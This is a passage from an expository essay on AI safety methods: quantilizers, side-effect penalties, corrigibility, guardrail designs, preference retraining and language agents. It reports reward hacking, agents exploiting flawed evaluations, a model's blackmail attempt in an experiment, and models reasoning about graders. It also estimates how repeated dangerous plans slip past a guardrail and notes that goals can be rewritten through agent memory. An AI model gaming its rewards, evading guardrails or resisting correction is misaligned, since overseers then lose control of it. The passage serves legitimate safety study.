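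Unlike a quantilizer, the KL penalty used in training language models sets no fixed limit on how much more likely an answer can become. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 20 points above all the others. With a penalty coefficient of β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies its relative weight by e²⁰, about 485 million, and gives it 99.8% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 1% would give it at most once in 10,000 answers.

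*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states, such as a robot that receives an inflated reward in the shower. The agent visits every state, then picks at random among those with high observed reward. If 1% of states are corrupt and rewards run from 0 to 1, the rule sets the threshold for high reward at 0.9. If at least a tenth of all states meet that threshold, at most a tenth of those states are corrupt, so the agent's true reward averages at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

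*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how designers would know how much risk they were taking. Lowering q improves performance up to a point, then leads to failure, possibly without warning. The risk also accumulates, so an agent that takes 100 steps, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, has nearly a 10% chance of at least one disaster. Random choice does not remove the tendency to keep options open either. In the earlier example of a robot with one shutdown state and three rooms, a quantilizer that starts from a uniform distribution still ends up in a room three times out of four, averaged over the possible orders of reward.

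### Penalties for side effects

A robot told only to cross a room quickly has no reason to walk around a vase. Instead of listing everything it should leave alone, designers can subtract a general penalty for changing the world:

adjusted reward = R − λ · (distance from a baseline state)

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) treats the baseline state and the measure of distance from it as separate choices. If the baseline is the starting state, a robot has an incentive to stop other people from changing things. If the baseline is the state that would have resulted had the robot never acted, it has an incentive to undo its own good work. A stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

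The distance must reflect how much damage the robot does. Suppose a room contains two vases, each intact or broken, which makes four possible arrangements. Breaking one vase makes two arrangements unreachable, and breaking the other leaves only one of the original four. A measure based only on whether the robot can restore the starting state adds no penalty for the second vase, because breaking the first already made restoration impossible. Relative reachability penalizes the fraction of arrangements lost, so breaking the second vase raises the penalty from 1/2 to 3/4. A related measure, attainable utility, is based on how much an action changes the robot's ability to pursue various other goals.

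*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a penalty of this kind in a small set of written rewards. It proves that these rewards are enough to make an agent accept correction in a one-round off-switch game where the agent and the human observe different things.

### Which of these work on a language model?

| Method | What designers write down | While the model runs | During training |
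|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the objective | Beliefs about what people want and how their decisions reveal it | A prompt can ask the model to check with the user, but there is no belief to set | Reward the model for deferring |
| Utility indifference | Two utility functions and a payment | There is no utility to adjust | Adjust the reward for interrupted tasks |
| Quantilizer | A base distribution, a score and q | A program can sample many answers and pick at random from the best | The model can learn to imitate those picks |
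| Side-effect penalty | A baseline, a distance and λ | A separate program would have to predict each action's effects | Subtract the penalty from the reward |

The quantilizer is the easiest of these methods to apply to language models because the model supplies the base distribution. Best-of-N sampling already has a bound similar to the quantilizer's, since choosing among 100 answers makes any particular answer at most 100 times as likely. Both methods are still limited by how safe the model's ordinary answers are.

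The other methods mostly apply to training, and their guarantees don't automatically carry over to the finished model. A model trained with a side-effect penalty may have learned to protect vases rather than to avoid side effects in general. Training may still produce good results. *The Veto Variable* describes an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown could make a model stably accept correction. This is a prediction about what training produces, whereas the off-switch result follows from the robot's stated objective.

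### Current designs with a separate objective

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an agent that works much like a planner with learned parts. A world model predicts the consequences of possible actions, a cost module scores those consequences, and the agent searches for the actions with the lowest cost. Designers fix part of the cost, while a trained critic estimates future costs. LeCun calls the approach objective-driven AI and would use fixed costs as guardrails. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a world model released in 2025, implements part of this design. It lets a robot arm choose movements whose predicted result resembles a picture of the goal, and a user can change the goal by supplying another picture. But the similarity score depends on learned representations, so it is harder to read than an explicitly written cost.

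David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a stricter program in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It requires a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that either proves the AI system meets the specification or puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't. They want the proof to cover the system's effects in the world, not only a network's outputs as Reluplex's proofs did for ACAS Xu, and this makes the world model the hardest part.

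Yoshua Bengio proposed Scientist AI in 2025 and founded a nonprofit, LawZero, that year to develop it. The system would have no goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that statements are true, including the statement that another system's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. People could change the definition of harm and the threshold separately. In 2026 all three proposals are still research programs, and the strongest general-purpose AI systems are trained language models.

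### Plans that exploit the evaluation

In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Alex Turner argues that an agent that searches for the plan with the highest evaluation has an incentive to find plans that the evaluation overrates, and that a better search finds more of them. He compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about how a model of his mother would rate his plans. The second child benefits from any plan that fools the model. Turner would rather have agents whose values shape which plans they consider.

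One reply is that the danger depends on what kind of errors the evaluation makes and how far the search reaches. Modest random errors do less harm than gaps like those AlphaEvolve exploited. Designers can restrict which plans are allowed or use a quantilizer. Another reply is that a proof leaves less to exploit than an estimate. But a proof holds only within its world model, which may lack an important rule, as one of Aguilar Martín's game models did.

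Defenders of written evaluations can also point out that an agent with learned values still has to compare plans, and its internal comparisons may be wrong too. Leela's network, for example, ranks safe moves higher even when a sacrifice wins. Turner's objection is therefore strongest against a broad search guided by a learned score, such as LeCun's critic, and does not favor implicit values in general. A guardrail like Bengio's is safer if the system proposing plans isn't trying to get past it. If the guardrail misses one dangerous plan in 1,000 and its mistakes are independent, a system that keeps submitting dangerous plans has a 63% chance of getting one through within 1,000 attempts.

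### Rewriting preferences by training

Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace a language model's fitted utilities with those of a simulated citizen assembly. For each of 12,746 forced choices, a larger model voted in the roles of six Americans with profiles based on census data. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes, with a second loss term to keep the model's activations on ordinary text close to their original values. On held-out questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and a separate measure of political bias fell.

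The pairs in these questions were new, but most of the outcomes in them had appeared in training. The training set contained about 55 comparisons for each of the 373 outcomes, so the test gives little evidence of how the model would rank a new outcome. In open-ended questions, the retrained model chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before retraining. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model still uses its utilities. They did not test whether retraining changed the model's advice or its work on tasks. A real assembly might also vote differently from a language model playing its members.

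Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have specific levels of risk aversion, β = 0.0001 and β = 0.0045. They calculated how strongly a chooser with each β should favor one portfolio over another, and trained the copies to match. On new menus of portfolios, the fitted values were 0.000087 and 0.004560. Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their reported standard errors, each estimate is more than three standard errors from its target. The differences are still tiny compared with the original model's β of about 0.009.

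Training also raised both copies' reflexivity scores from 0.836 to above 0.98, meaning that they treated identical portfolios almost equally. Adding a worse portfolio affected the near-neutral copy slightly less than the original model, but affected the more cautious copy more than the original. All the choices were single-token answers about portfolios. To test whether the new attitude to risk holds more widely, researchers could have the retrained models manage a simulated budget over many steps, with written reasoning, and fit β to the resulting decisions.

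### Constitutions and goals in words

In Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, a language model criticizes and rewrites its answers according to written principles, then uses the same principles to compare pairs of answers. Those comparisons train a reward model. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, which explains the reasons behind many of its rules. Anyone can read such a document, but editing it doesn't change a trained model until developers retrain it, much as editing ACAS X's costs doesn't change the tables already on aircraft. The document also doesn't guarantee the behavior it describes. Anthropic was already training with a constitution when Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in the company's own experiment.

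A language agent stores its goal outside the network. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) describes programs that keep an agent's goals, beliefs and plans as English sentences and repeatedly prompt a language model for the next action. The paper contrasts these agents with a robot that researchers wanted to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. A language agent could read the goal "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model's common sense would rule out flipping. Changing the sentence gives the agent a new goal without retraining.

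On this basis, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI escaping human control could fall from Carlsmith's figure of about 10% to 1.9%, or to 0.05%. The lower figures come from assumed reductions in several probabilities, not from experiments. The argument also assumes that the system actually pursues the goal stated in the sentence. They consider the possibility that a future language model has its own goals and writes plans to serve them. They reply that the model would not know that its answers control an agent, and that it could carry out a long-term scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's readable memory.

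This reply is less convincing than it once was. Developers now train language models to act as agents, and models such as o3 sometimes reason about who is grading them. Yamin and colleagues also found, in medical decisions, that written instructions are an imprecise control. The written goal clearly influences a language agent, but the network's training still affects how the agent interprets and pursues that goal.

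### What explicitness buys and what it costs

An inspector can read a planner's reward table to learn what the search is optimizing, but with a language agent she knows only what someone asked for. Changing the tiger's penalty in that table alters the plan for every belief, whereas developers have to run tests to discover the effects of giving a language agent a new instruction or retraining it. Proof has the strictest requirements, because it needs both a written specification and a model of the world, and it doesn't cover harms that either of them omits.

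To get these benefits, designers must describe what matters in terms the system can compute. This is manageable for avoiding collisions between aircraft but very hard for a general assistant. A replaceable objective is also easier for an attacker to change. Someone who can write to a language agent's memory can give it a new goal, whereas changing preferences spread across a network's weights normally takes further training.

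Developers can sometimes combine the two approaches by letting a language model propose actions and having a small program check those with easily described effects, such as payments or file deletions. A spending limit in the program is explicit, and an engineer can change it quickly. The program protects only against the actions it covers, and only as long as the model cannot alter the program or find another way to spend the money.
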